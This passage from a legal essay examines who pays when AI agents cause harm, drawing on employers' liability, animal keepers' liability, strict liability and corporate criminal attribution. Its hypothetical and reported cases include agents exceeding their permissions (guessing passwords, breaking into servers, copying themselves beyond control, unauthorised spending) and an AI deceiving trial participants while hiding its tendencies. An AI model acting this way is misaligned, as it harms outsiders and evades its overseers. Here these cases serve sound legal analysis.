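Cheong, Hua and colleagues object in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that the scope tests don't translate to AI. Courts use signs such as drunkenness or personal motives to decide that an employee was acting outside the job, and AI agents show neither. This is a good objection to the purpose test but a weak one to Friendly's, which depends on the employer's business. His test also avoids a strange result of the purpose and close-connection tests, which would protect B most when its agent's behaviour had least to do with the task. When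 Morrisons escaped liability, the victims could still sue Skelton, the employee who had gone to prison for the leak. If the mining is outside the scope of employment, there is no employee to sue in B's place.

### No wrong to pass on

The scope tests matter only if the agent has committed a wrong, and under current law it can't, because only legal persons owe a duty of care. The agent that enters a server is in much the same position as the Weetabix driver, in that it caused the damage but did not break the law.

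*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) notes that the *Restatement* expressly says a computer program can't be an agent in the legal sense and calls programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". The *Restatement* qualifies this with "at present", which leaves room for a different rule.

The problem with applying employers' liability to an AI agent is that the agent has no duty to breach, not simply that nobody can sue it. In *Broom v Morgan* (1953), a woman was injured at work by the carelessness of her husband, who had the same employer. The law of the time barred her from suing him, but the employer still had to pay because the husband had breached his duty.

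*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) shows how replacing a person with an AI system can remove a victim's claim. In its example, a prisoner will lose some of his eyesight unless he takes a medicine daily for a month. The warden wants to punish him for being rude to a guard, so she forges a doctor's note and the pharmacy stops the medicine. The state is immune from being sued, but the prisoner can sue the warden for violating his constitutional rights, and the state will probably pay the damages for her. If an AI warden did the same, the prisoner couldn't sue it, because it isn't a "person" under the civil rights statute. The state would therefore have no damages to pay on the warden's behalf, and the medical staff would be innocent because the AI had deceived them.

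English law has the same gap. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts under the judge Geoffrey Vos, published a statement on AI harms on 7 July 2026. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Taskforce started from the premise that AI systems have no legal personality. It follows that an employer can't be vicariously liable for an AI system, though it can be for an employee who uses one carelessly. The statement isn't law, but Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* reports that English judges have adopted the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

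The final statement also covers non-delegable duties, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability*. An organisation keeps such a duty even when it gives the work to somebody else. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a ten-year-old pupil suffered brain damage during a school swimming lesson that a contractor provided. The Supreme Court held that the education authority owed her a non-delegable duty, so it would be liable if the contractor's staff had been careless. By the same logic, a hospital that let an AI agent perform part of its treatment could be liable for breaking its own duty, without anyone having to treat the agent as a wrongdoer. This kind of duty doesn't help the owner of the hacked server, because the owner was never in the care of A, B or C.

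### Air Canada's chatbot and Workday's screening software

Commentators often cite two cases as proof that companies answer for their AI systems as they do for employees. Neither case decided that.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including the chatbot that had misled Jake Moffatt about bereavement fares. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages. It treated the chatbot as part of Air Canada's website and the carelessness as the airline's own, so it didn't have to decide whether a chatbot can be an employee or commit a wrong. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. The decision supports customers who rely on what a company's chatbot says, but it doesn't bind courts or settle who pays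 when an AI agent harms a stranger.

*Mobley v. Workday* concerns software that helps employers screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and that it discriminated against him. American employment discrimination statutes cover an employer's agents as well as the employer. In July 2024, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, allowed Mobley to pursue claims that the software had discriminatory effects, because he had plausibly alleged that employers delegated the task of rejecting candidates to Workday. She dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination and did not accept that Workday was an employment agency. In May 2025, she provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over.

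The "agent" in *Mobley* is Workday, a corporation with legal duties of its own. Lin did not hold that the software was an agent or that Workday was vicariously liable for it, and neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated. The case may still matter a great deal to companies like A, because it suggests that a supplier can be directly liable when its customers let its software make their decisions. But the case depends on the wording of discrimination statutes, which has no equivalent in the ordinary law of trespass and negligence.

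### Treating the agent as an employee

Mihailis Diamantis, an American scholar of corporate law, proposes to solve the missing-wrong problem by having courts treat some algorithms as though they were employees. In *Algorithms Acting Badly* (2021), he argues that the existing rule rests on an outdated assumption that corporations act only through people. Because companies are liable for their employees' wrongs, they have a strong reason to train, monitor and discipline employees, but they have too little reason to do the same for their algorithms. He writes mainly for judges, who created *respondeat superior* and could extend it without waiting for a legislature.

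Under the test in Diamantis's *Employed Algorithms* (2022), a corporation employs an algorithm if it exercises substantial control over it and derives substantial benefits from it. The corporation would then be liable for harm the algorithm caused, just as if a human employee had caused it. A court wouldn't need to find that the algorithm had broken a duty, only that a human who did the same thing would have committed a wrong. A human who guessed the password to a stranger's server would have done so. Diamantis says some companies are already automating work to limit their liability, and his rule would remove that advantage. The rule would also extend to corporate crime, where the case for it is weaker because the state would be punishing the company as well as making it pay.

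B would fit this definition, since it sets the agent's permissions and earns fees from its work. A would often fit too. C benefits from one job but controls little. Treating the agent as a human employee works less well when the wrong depends on a state of mind, as fraud does, because the court would have to decide what an imaginary employee was thinking.

Brady raises a different objection in *Beyond Respondeat Superior*, which is that a human employee can depart from the company's plans, while an AI system carries out the company's own design. Brady would therefore treat the system as part of the company. This makes some sense for a firm that builds a system for its own use, but it is much less convincing for B, which bought its agent from A and designed almost nothing. Treating the agent as part of B also wouldn't help the server's owner, since B would pay either way.

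In *Vicarious Liability for AI*, Diamantis (2023) lists criteria for any model of vicarious liability for algorithms, including good outcomes and a realistic chance of adoption, and finds that most available models fail to meet them.

### Duties without personhood

O'Keefe and his co-authors would change the law at an earlier point by giving AI agents legal duties. They call an entity a "legal actor" if the law treats its acts as its own and imposes duties on it. A legal actor needn't be a legal person, because the law can grant rights and impose duties separately. It protects young children while expecting very little of them, so it could also impose duties on something that has no rights. In response to the objection that an AI agent is only a tool, *Law-Following AI* argues that although nobody blames a knife for a stabbing, it would be reasonable to require a knife to retract its blade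 if it could do so and could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder.

In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) evaluates the idea of giving AI agents legal duties without making them legal persons, and finds an analogue in Spanish law. Spain's tax code can impose duties on an inheritance that nobody has yet accepted, although the inheritance isn't a legal person. But an inheritance usually has assets to pay with. An AI agent has none, so giving it a duty helps a victim only if somebody else must pay when the agent breaks it.

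O'Keefe et al. mainly want to prevent such breaches. Developers and deployers would have to design agents that refuse illegal orders, and in the most sensitive government work they would have to demonstrate this before deployment. O'Keefe et al. contrast these agents with an "AI henchman", which is loyal to its principal and breaks the law whenever that benefits the principal. They do not claim that their proposal should alter the background liability rules. They regard it as a complement to vicarious liability, and they suggest that legislators could make developers liable for harm when an agent that wasn't designed to follow the law violates a duty.

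In the server owner's case, then, the proposal would establish the missing wrong but still leave the owner without a defendant. A legislature that only wanted to compensate victims could more simply make whoever deploys an agent liable for anything the agent does that would be a tort if a human did it. Giving agents duties of their own is more useful where money is a poor remedy. The prisoner in the example would rather keep his eyesight than win damages, and an AI warden that refused to forge the note would protect his eyesight.

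### Who the employer would be

Both proposals require a court to decide who counts as an AI agent's employer, and there are several candidates. The borrowed-servant rule already covers workers whom one firm lends to another. In *Mersey Docks v Coggins & Griffith* (1946), Liverpool's harbour authority had hired out a crane and its driver to a firm of stevedores, and the driver carelessly injured a man. Under the contract, the driver was the stevedores' servant. The House of Lords nevertheless held the harbour authority liable, because the stevedores could tell the driver what to move but not how to work the crane.

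By that reasoning A looks like the employer, since A's training largely determines how the agent works, while B and C mostly tell it what to do. But B also controls how the agent works, because B's permissions determine which machines it can reach. A court wouldn't have to choose between A and B. In *Viasystems v Thermal Transfer* (2005), a fitter's mate crawled through ducting and broke a sprinkler, flooding a factory. The Court of Appeal held two firms vicariously liable because both were entitled to control his work. C resembles a taxi passenger, who chooses the destination but doesn't employ the driver.

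Lee's *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* (2025) argues that agency law lacks adequate tools for dealing with developers. She calls them shadow principals because they exert "persistent, extensive, obscured, though incomplete influence" over an agent that is supposedly acting for its user. The stevedores knew that the harbour authority had trained the crane driver and could dismiss him, but C can't see which of the agent's habits come from A. Lee would adapt agency law rather than abandon it, and *Viasystems* suggests that English judges, at least, have a precedent to build on.

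Cheong and colleagues are more pessimistic. They think agency law depends on there being one principal and one agent, whereas a model's trainer, its host, the application's developer and the user all shape what an AI agent does. They also think AI agents can't perform the four main duties an agent owes a principal: loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience. On loyalty, they cite tests of 23 language models, most of which recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. On disclosure, they cite a finding that the computing used for the same coding task can vary thirtyfold between runs, so an agent can't reliably tell its user in advance what a job will cost.

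These are good reasons for users not to trust an AI agent as they would a lawyer, but they do little to justify sparing the employer, because the four duties protect the principal, not outsiders such as the owner of the server. Human employees can also be disloyal, careless and disobedient, which is largely why outsiders need a claim against the employer. Cheong and colleagues point out that liability can't deter an AI agent, which has no money or reputation to lose, but the liability would fall on A and B, which have both. Cheong and colleagues also accept the idea behind *respondeat superior*, that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to manage the risk, and suggest strict liability for defined categories of harm.

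Kolt sees a more serious danger in basing liability on control, because a company could then reduce its liability by giving the agent more freedom. Kolt would instead consider each party's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to pay for it, which would usually point to A and B before C. The ordinary test of employment already avoids part of the problem, because it depends on the *right* to control, which B has even if it never looks at the permissions page. But a developer that publishes its model for download may lose that right and escape liability. In claims based on the developer's own conduct, greater autonomy may instead increase liability. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports the Taskforce's view that a developer is more likely to be liable in English law the more its system can do without human input.

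### Sorting cases by what the logs show

*Acting with AI*, by Yiheng Yao of Stanford, avoids choosing one employer for every case. Yao would have courts examine the agent's log and classify the particular step that caused the harm. They would consider

1. whether a human had set an overall goal,
2. whether a chain of subgoals or tool calls connects that goal to the harmful step,
3. whether the step was within the agent's declared capabilities and permissions, and
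4. whether the agent crossed a high-risk boundary without confirmation, for example by doing something irreversible or something that affects outsiders.

When an agent causes harm by pursuing the user's goal through unauthorised means, Yao compares it to an independent contractor. The user is usually not liable, because they chose the goal but not the method. Responsibility moves to the developer or deployer that failed to restrict the agent. Yao's example is Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). The sponsorship was a means to what he wanted, but a general request for access doesn't authorise a payment of that size. Heyneman might share the blame if he had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to spend.

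If no chain connects the step to the user's goal, Yao compares the step to a "frolic", the traditional name for an employee's complete departure from the job. The user is then not liable, and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design. Yao applies this to a companion chatbot that drifts into encouraging self-harm, which the user never sought.

Where a person follows an AI system's advice, Yao uses the rules on professional negligence. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York court sanctioned lawyers who had filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Under Yao's framework, the lawyers would bear most of the blame if ChatGPT's output had included an instruction to check the citations, but its developer might share the blame if the output had presented the citations as genuine.

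One incident can fall into more than one category. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its contribution. The agent's operator had told it to find bugs and blog about its work, but hadn't reviewed the post. Yao treats the original instruction as ordinary delegation and the attack as drift. The operator's share of responsibility depends on how much freedom they knowingly gave the agent and whether they ignored warning signs.

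In the hypothetical case, copying the code library would be an unauthorised means to C's goal, while mining cryptocurrency would be a frolic. C would normally owe nothing for either. The method has the advantage of relying on records that a court can read, and Yao would count missing or selective logs against the company that controlled them. A frolic usually frees the employer from liability, but under this method the strangest behaviour counts most heavily against the developer.

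Yao calls A's liability strict, but many American states require proof of a reasonable alternative design. If A has already installed every safeguard worth its cost, the server's owner may be unable to identify such a design and would again get nothing. Diamantis's rule would make A or B pay for that break-in, because an employer must pay for a human employee's wrong even when nobody could have supervised the employee better.

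## Animal keepers' liability applied to AI agents

Neither a dog nor an AI agent can commit a tort, but a dog's keeper often has to pay when it bites someone. Employers' liability requires a tort by the employee, so the owner of a server hacked by an AI agent can't rely on it. Animal law avoids this problem because the victim doesn't have to show that the dog broke a duty.

### Wild animals, domestic animals and the first bite

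The common law classifies animals by species. Under section 22 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, anyone who owns or possesses a wild animal is strictly liable for the physical harm it causes. An animal counts as wild if it belongs to a category that people have not generally domesticated and that is likely to injure someone unless restrained.

The keeper of an animal from a dangerous species is strictly liable for harm it does, even if the cage was strong or the animal was gentle. In *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus* (1957), a small dog barked at a circus elephant, which chased the dog and knocked down a booth with a woman inside. The judge thought this elephant was no more dangerous than a cow, but he held the circus strictly liable because English law treats elephants as a dangerous species.

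For domestic animals, section 23 imposes strict liability only on keepers who know, or have reason to know, that their animal has dangerous tendencies abnormal for its category. Lawyers call this knowledge *scienter*. Without it, keepers are liable only for negligence. A keeper who has watched a dog lunge at visitors already knows enough, despite the saying that every dog gets one free bite. Many American states, including California, have dropped the knowledge requirement for dog bites.

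The harm must also come from the danger that justifies strict liability. If a visitor trips over a sleeping dog that has a habit of biting, the visitor still has to prove negligence.

### Horses on a Devon road

In England and Wales, the Animals Act 1971 replaced the common law rules. It keeps strict liability for dangerous species. For any other animal, section 2(2) makes the keeper strictly liable if

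1. the animal was likely to cause that kind of damage unless restrained, or any such damage was likely to be severe,
2. this was due to characteristics that the species doesn't normally have, or normally has only at particular times or in particular circumstances, and
3. the keeper knew of those characteristics.

One night in 1996, something frightened three horses in a field in Devon. They broke through the fencing and ran about a mile to a dual carriageway, where one collided with Hasan Mirvahedy's car, seriously injuring him. The trial judge found that the owners, the Henleys, weren't negligent because they had fenced the field adequately.

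*Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003) concerned the second condition. Horses don't usually bolt in panic, but almost any horse will if it is frightened enough. The House of Lords held by three to two that behaviour meets this condition even if it is normal for the species in particular circumstances. The Henleys knew that horses panic, so they had to pay. The dissenting judges would have limited strict liability to animals that are unusual for their kind.

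The panic also had to cause the crash. If a walker had left the gate open and the horses had wandered calmly onto the road, the Henleys would probably not have been liable without fault.

### *People v. Knoller* and the criminal grades

Marjorie Knoller and her husband, Robert Noel, were lawyers who kept two large dogs, Bane and Hera, in their San Francisco flat. A vet had warned them in writing that the dogs would be a liability in any household. Witnesses later described about thirty occasions when the dogs had threatened or attacked people or other animals, and Bane had badly bitten Noel's finger. In January 2001, Knoller was bringing Bane back to the flat without a muzzle when he attacked a neighbour, Diane Whipple, in the hallway and killed her.

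A jury convicted both of them of involuntary manslaughter and of a California felony that covers people who keep an animal they know is dangerous and, by failing to use ordinary care, let it kill someone. It also convicted Knoller, who had been in charge of Bane, of second-degree murder. California allows a murder conviction without intent to kill if the defendant acted with "implied malice".

The courts disagreed about what Knoller had to know to be guilty of murder. The trial judge ordered a new trial on the murder charge because he thought she had not known that her conduct was highly likely to kill. The appeal court thought it was enough that she consciously disregarded a risk of serious injury. In 2007 the California Supreme Court rejected both tests. It held that Knoller had to know she was endangering somebody's life and consciously disregard that danger. The following year, a trial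 judge applied this test, reinstated the murder conviction and sentenced her to 15 years to life.

English law also makes it an offence under the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 to own a dog that is dangerously out of control, even if the owner was not at fault. The owner can go to prison for up to 14 years if the dog kills someone. But the owner must have contributed to the situation somehow. In *R v Robinson-Pierre* (2013), the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction of a man whose pit bull attacked police after they broke down his door.

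For a developer, the equivalent of the vet's letter would be an evaluator's report on that particular model. Suppose it described the agent interfering with hospital equipment, and managers then connected the agent to another hospital without safeguards. A California prosecutor could argue that the managers knew they were endangering lives. Company A knows only that its agent threatens data and money, which isn't enough for murder under *Knoller*, however often the break-ins happen.

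### Whether a frontier model is a wild species

AI models resemble domesticated animals in that developers train them to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests, and hundreds of millions of people now use them. But people bred dogs for thousands of years, while a developer trains a new model in months and can't fully explain the result. Under *Behrens*, a particular model's good behaviour wouldn't settle whether models count as domesticated.

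It is also unclear whether a model is likely to do harm unless restrained, because A's agent causes no harm in 49,999 runs out of 50,000. But the Animals Act treats an undomesticated species as dangerous if any damage it causes is likely to be severe, however rare that damage is. That test fits a model that could shut down a power grid better than it fits A's coding agent, which is closer to a horse. The classification should therefore depend on what each model can do.

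Judges would find such a line hard to draw, but a legislature could draw it. Britain's Dangerous Wild Animals Act 1976 lists the species that nobody may keep without a licence and liability insurance. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a similar bill for states to adopt. The bill declares that developing, training and releasing a frontier model is abnormally dangerous, and excludes models built for a single well-defined task from its definition of high-capability models. A developer could not use the model's autonomy as a defence.

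### Other copies and new versions

If A's agent is treated as a domestic animal, its record matters. One Alsatian's bite is almost no evidence about other Alsatians, but copies of a model share the same trained parameters, so a break-in by one copy is evidence about all of them. It therefore makes more sense for a court to treat the model as one animal working in many places. Treating every run as a separate animal would make scienter almost meaningless, because each run ends with the job and rarely has a chance to cause harm again. Instructions and tools still matter, because a break-in by a copy with a command line is little evidence about a copy that can only answer customers' questions.

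Each keeper's knowledge is assessed separately. The Animals Act requires actual knowledge, but treats what an employee in charge of the animal knew as known to the keeper. A would therefore be on notice once the engineers running the agent had traced a break-in to it. Firm B would be on notice once somebody told it about the break-in. Under section 23, B might be on notice earlier, once the incident was so well known in the trade that B had reason to know of it. Customer C would rarely know of any such incident.

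Section 23 compares the animal with others of its category. If every coding agent on the market guesses passwords when it gets stuck, A's agent isn't abnormal and A is liable only for negligence. Oddly, this means A's defence would get stronger if other companies' agents became more dangerous. *Mirvahedy* avoids this result. An agent that normally respects other people's servers but breaks in when it can't finish a job any other way is like a horse that bolts when terrified, and a keeper who knew of the tendency would be strictly liable even if all agents shared it.

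A new version of the agent shouldn't automatically count as one whose tendencies A doesn't know, just as an owner who sends a dog to obedience classes still knows that it has bitten people. If A retrains the agent and sees no break-ins in 10,000 tests, that is weak evidence that the tendency has gone, because the old version would have passed the same test 82% of the time. A model that A trains from scratch is more like a puppy from the same breeder. A may have reason to expect the same fault, which could satisfy section 23, but suspicion isn't enough under the Animals Act, which requires knowledge. Developers replace their models so often that they might never acquire scienter under the English rule. A legislature could prevent this by presuming that a tendency persists until the developer has good evidence that it has gone.

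### Who keeps an AI agent

Section 23 covers both owners and possessors, and under the Animals Act a keeper is usually anyone who owns or possesses the animal. An animal can have several keepers at once. A owns the model and runs it on its own computers, while B decides which machines the agent can reach, so both look like keepers.

*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) divides responsibility according to the decisions each party made. The developer is responsible for the model's general dispositions, the deployer for its standing instructions and safeguards, and the user for the request. Hilbert also cites a case in which parents who knew about online bullying had a continuing duty to supervise their child, and argues that companies have a similar duty after they release an agent. That duty requires only reasonable supervision, whereas a keeper who knows that an animal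 is dangerous (scienter) is liable even if they supervised it well.

In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) suggests that the company hosting a model and the user might be jointly and severally liable, so the victim could recover the whole loss from either. This seems fair if the user is a company running thousands of agents, but harsh on C, who ordered one programming job and had no warning.

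In *Flack v Hudson* (2001), a woman died when the horse she was riding bolted from farm machinery. The horse's owner knew it was afraid of such machines, but the rider did not. The Court of Appeal held that one keeper can be liable to another under the Animals Act. If A's agent destroyed B's own database because of a tendency that A knew about and B did not, B could make the same argument.

The other situation is escape. Someone who loses possession of an animal remains its keeper until another person becomes its keeper. If A's agent copied itself to a machine outside A's control, A would still be responsible for it, as a zoo is for an escaped wolf. But if A published the model for anyone to download, each person who took a copy would become its keeper, and A would have a good argument that it was no longer the keeper.

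### Weil's case for strict liability

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the American law professor Gabriel Weil compares frontier AI development to keeping a pet tiger or blasting with dynamite. He thinks the scope of negligence law is too narrow. If he ran somebody over in his SUV, a court would consider whether he had been speeding or texting, but not whether he needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the risk. Similarly, a court would examine how A tested its agent, but probably not whether A should have released it.

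The liability rule affects how much people use the agent as well as how safe it is. Even after A buys the second model to check commands, the agent causes strangers an average loss of $1 a job. A job worth only 50 cents to C therefore does more harm than good, but nobody is negligent and C has no reason to stop. Under strict liability, A would add about $1 to the price of each job, and C would not use the agent for that one.

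The legal basis would be section 20 of the *Restatement*, which imposes strict liability for an activity that is not in common use and that creates a foreseeable and "highly significant" risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. In his 2024 summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil argues that courts could apply this to training and deploying systems whose properties nobody can reliably predict or control. Porcaro would apply it to advanced AI's risk to digital infrastructure, partly because judges would no longer have to interpret the latest research to decide what reasonable care was.

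Porcaro accepts that the physical harm requirement is an obstacle. Sections 22 and 23 have the same limit, since animals seldom cause purely financial loss. If A's agent only reads the files on a server, a judge would have to extend the rule, or a legislature change it, for it to apply.

The common-use requirement is another difficulty. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to spread as more companies learn to build such models, which would make the activity harder to call uncommon. It could count as common even though only a few companies train the most advanced models. The *Restatement* treats supplying electricity as common even where a single company does it, because the wires are everywhere. Weil accepts that applying section 20 to software would significantly extend the law, and would welcome legislation.

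Ramakrishnan also notes that courts have applied the doctrine to people who use dangerous things and generally not to those who sell them. The seller of a gun isn't strictly liable for a murder, because the danger lies in the gun's misuse. A could make the same argument if C ordered an attack, but less easily if the agent broke in without being asked while running on A's own computers.

### Requests, benefits and deterrence

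Many harms from AI begin with a user's request, whereas a tiger's attack does not. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to steal from a cryptocurrency wallet. He thinks no court would make the developer pay merely because the model's lessons made the theft possible. Weil answers a similar comparison with guns by arguing that nobody can make a gun that works for home defence but not for murder, while AI developers can build safeguards against misuse. Safeguards can block a request to attack a power grid, but they can't limit programming lessons to honest people.

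Animal law offers a useful limit, because a keeper is strictly liable only for the animal's characteristic danger. Weil would similarly apply strict liability only to foreseeable harms that arise from the activity's inherent danger. An agent shows a dangerous tendency of its own when it breaks into a server to finish an ordinary job, but not when a pupil misuses a programming lesson it gave.

AI also has much wider benefits than keeping a tiger. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, observes that activities subject to strict liability, like transporting nuclear waste, usually have a narrow benefit, so society loses little if some of them are deterred. Slabe is sympathetic to Weil's proposal in tort, but uses this argument against strict criminal liability for AI companies. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI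 companies*, warns that strict liability could curtail open-source development and push AI companies into their customers' lines of business.

Weil replies that if AI's benefits exceed its risks, developers and their customers will be willing to pay for the harm and carry on at roughly the same pace. Liability would slow them down only when the expected harm approached the benefits, which is when he thinks they should slow down. If other people also benefit, he wants governments to subsidise the useful work.

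Ramakrishnan doubts that a subsidy would solve the problem. Suppose users ask a model how much of a common medicine they can safely take. A general subsidy gives the developer the same amount whatever the model answers, but strict liability makes the developer pay whenever someone uses the answer to harm themselves, so the developer will train the model to say too little. Only a subsidy for particular kinds of answer would correct this, and he doubts any government could run one.

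He is probably right about advice, but the argument is much weaker for break-ins. Strangers gain nothing when an agent guesses their passwords, and the rule is mostly meant to make A's agent more cautious around other people's servers. Ramakrishnan accepts that carefully drawn strict liability for clear malfunctions would largely escape his objections. Such a rule would also avoid another difficulty he raises, deciding where "abnormally dangerous" capabilities begin, because it is easier to judge what an agent did than everything it can do. A court would struggle to classify a model that can find flaws in sophisticated code, for example, because that ability is useful to both attackers and defenders.

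### Punitive damages for disasters that haven't happened

Strict liability can't make A pay more than it has. In the earlier example of a possible $100 billion disaster, A was worth $1 billion, so it expected to pay only $1 million of the $100 million in expected harm each year. Weil proposes recovering the remaining $99 million through punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals the same danger.

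Weil's example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it manipulates some into taking part, and the drug injures them. Neither the developer nor the drug company wanted the deception, and a more cunning system might have hidden such tendencies until it could do far more damage. Weil would make the responsible company pay for the injuries and for the risk of that larger disaster.

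Suppose A's four break-ins a year come from the fault that could cause the $100 billion disaster. A court would add $99 million ÷ 4 = $24.75 million to each award. If a break-in happened only once in ten years, the court would have to add $990 million, nearly everything A has. If it happened once a century, the court would have to add $9.9 billion, which A could not pay. As Weil acknowledges, the method works only if near misses are much more common than the disasters they foreshadow. Punitive damages can cover a harm up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss if there are 1,000 near misses for each disaster, but only 10 times that loss if there are 10.

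The proposal would also require changes to American law. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, but Weil wants them available even where the company was careful. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, he points out that legal economists have long criticised that requirement as poorly suited to deterrence.

The US Constitution may be a greater obstacle. An extra $24.75 million on a $500,000 loss is a ratio of about 50 to 1, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court said that few awards above a single-digit ratio would be lawful. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), the Court had upheld $10 million in punitive damages on a $19,000 loss, partly because the scheme could have cost the victim much more. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) it forbade juries to punish a defendant for harming people who are not parties to the case, and most potential victims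 of an AI disaster would not be parties.

Punitive damages could also encourage A to prevent the small harms that serve as warnings without reducing the underlying danger. For example, A might stop the break-ins by blocking the agent's usual route into servers, without changing whatever led it to break in. Weil would therefore base the award heavily on how much the precautions against the small harm would also reduce the risk of the large one. Courts would need good estimates of how much the precautions reduce each risk, and he wants safety researchers to develop methods for making them.

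Weil would also require insurance. According to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), the required cover would increase with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. A could train or release such a model only if an insurer offered a policy A could afford, which would help if A's managers underestimated the danger. But the insurer would need much the same risk estimates as the court, and no policy could cover the largest disasters. If near misses prove rare, Weil would consider requiring government approval before release, as the United States does for medicines.

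## Corporate guilt when a machine did the act

A company can face punitive damages in a civil claim, and a prosecutor can also charge the company itself with a crime. A corporation has no mind, so courts rely on rules of attribution, under which a person's act or state of mind counts as the organisation's. Judges and legislators designed most of these rules for crimes that employees commit, but in the invented case, none of company A's employees broke into a server.

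### The employee's crime as the company's crime

In 1904 the published rail rate for sugar from New York to Detroit was 23 cents per 100 pounds, and federal law forbade railways to charge anyone less. Two traffic managers at the New York Central railway agreed to refund five cents of that rate to keep a Detroit dealer from switching to boats. The trial court fined the assistant traffic manager $6,000 and the railway $108,000.

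In *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909), the railway objected that the fine punished its innocent stockholders, who had authorised nothing. The Supreme Court disagreed and held that a corporation can be charged with the "knowledge and purposes" of agents acting within their authority. It observed that the government had been unable to enforce the rebate laws while only individuals faced punishment, because the corporations kept the benefit.

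According to *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael, 2026), to convict a company today, federal prosecutors must normally prove that at least one employee satisfied every element of the crime while acting within the scope of employment and partly to benefit the company. If a salesman at A tells the agent to break into a rival's server so that A can win a contract, he is guilty of hacking, and so is A, even if its directors knew nothing about it. In the original story, no employee committed a crime, so there is no crime to attribute to A.

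### Adding up what employees know

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, James McDonough handed a teller at the Bank of New England several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and left with more than $10,000 in a single bundle of cash. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until it received a subpoena. A jury acquitted McDonough and two head tellers but convicted the bank.

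In *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the bank's conviction. The trial judge had told the jury that if several employees each knew part of the reporting requirement, the bank knew all of it. The bank objected that this made it a criminal for having poor internal communications. The court reasoned that large companies divide knowledge among departments and shouldn't be able to plead innocence because nobody combined what their employees knew.

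Critics usually object that adding up innocent people's knowledge can create a guilty mind. Elliott, in *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, imagines a tax preparer who unknowingly submits a return with a false figure while the one colleague who knows it is false is off sick. On a broad reading of the doctrine, their firm has knowingly filed a false return. In a civil fraud case against a government contractor, the D.C. Circuit (2010) refused to let a jury find knowledge by combining "scraps of 'innocent' knowledge". Solow, in NYU's *What Does A Corporation Have to “Know” To Be Criminally Prosecuted?*, argues that the doctrine isn't needed to catch companies that deliberately keep employees uninformed, because whoever arranged the secrecy is wilfully blind and prosecutors can attribute that person's guilt to the company.

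Many crimes also require intent, and Nyquist and colleagues find that courts have generally refused to piece together intent from several people's innocent knowledge. Even in the Bank of New England case, a witness testified that one head teller had deliberately not filed a report because McDonough was "a good customer". Pacific Gas & Electric, a California utility, was convicted in 2016 of safety violations after one of its pipelines exploded. According to Nyquist and colleagues, the judge's final instructions allowed the jury to find wilfulness only if a particular employee had acted wilfully, although Law Journal Newsletters (2016) reported that the government had won without proving any particular employee's guilty mind. Justice Department officials said in 2025 that they did not want to hold companies liable for knowledge spread across their employees.

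Suppose an engineer at firm A knows that the agent guesses passwords when it gets stuck, and an account manager there knows that firm B has given the agent unrestricted internet access. Neither realises that strangers' servers are at risk. If a court combines what they know, firm A comes closer to knowing about the danger, which could help a prosecutor prove knowledge or recklessness. The combined knowledge wouldn't prove hacking, which requires intentional access to a computer.

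Brady would count AI systems as part of the corporate collective whose knowledge courts add up. The agent's log records every break-in, so A might be treated as knowing about each one as it happened, even if the entry was in one of 200,000 logs that nobody had a reason to open. This is the problem of the sick colleague on a much larger scale. It would be fairer to treat A as knowing what is in a log once A had a reason to search it and could do so easily. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) proposes formal metrics for corporate knowledge that could give courts a more definite standard.

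### From the directing mind to the senior manager

English law was much narrower. A company was usually guilty of a crime requiring a guilty mind only if the person who committed it was its "directing mind and will", which in practice meant a director or someone close to the board. In the leading case, *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971), a Tesco supermarket advertised washing powder at a reduced price, ran out of the cheaper packets and put out full-price ones, and the branch manager failed to notice. Tesco had a defence if the offence was due to "another person" and the company had taken all reasonable precautions. The House of Lords held that the manager was another person because he was not part of the company's directing mind. Within weeks, according to Hansard (1971), an MP complained that nobody had expected a large company to escape "simply by blaming one of its managers".

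The old test was harsher on small firms. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Bill* (2025) explains that one or two directors often oversee everything a small company does, so prosecutors could easily find a directing mind. In a large company, responsibility is spread among many people.

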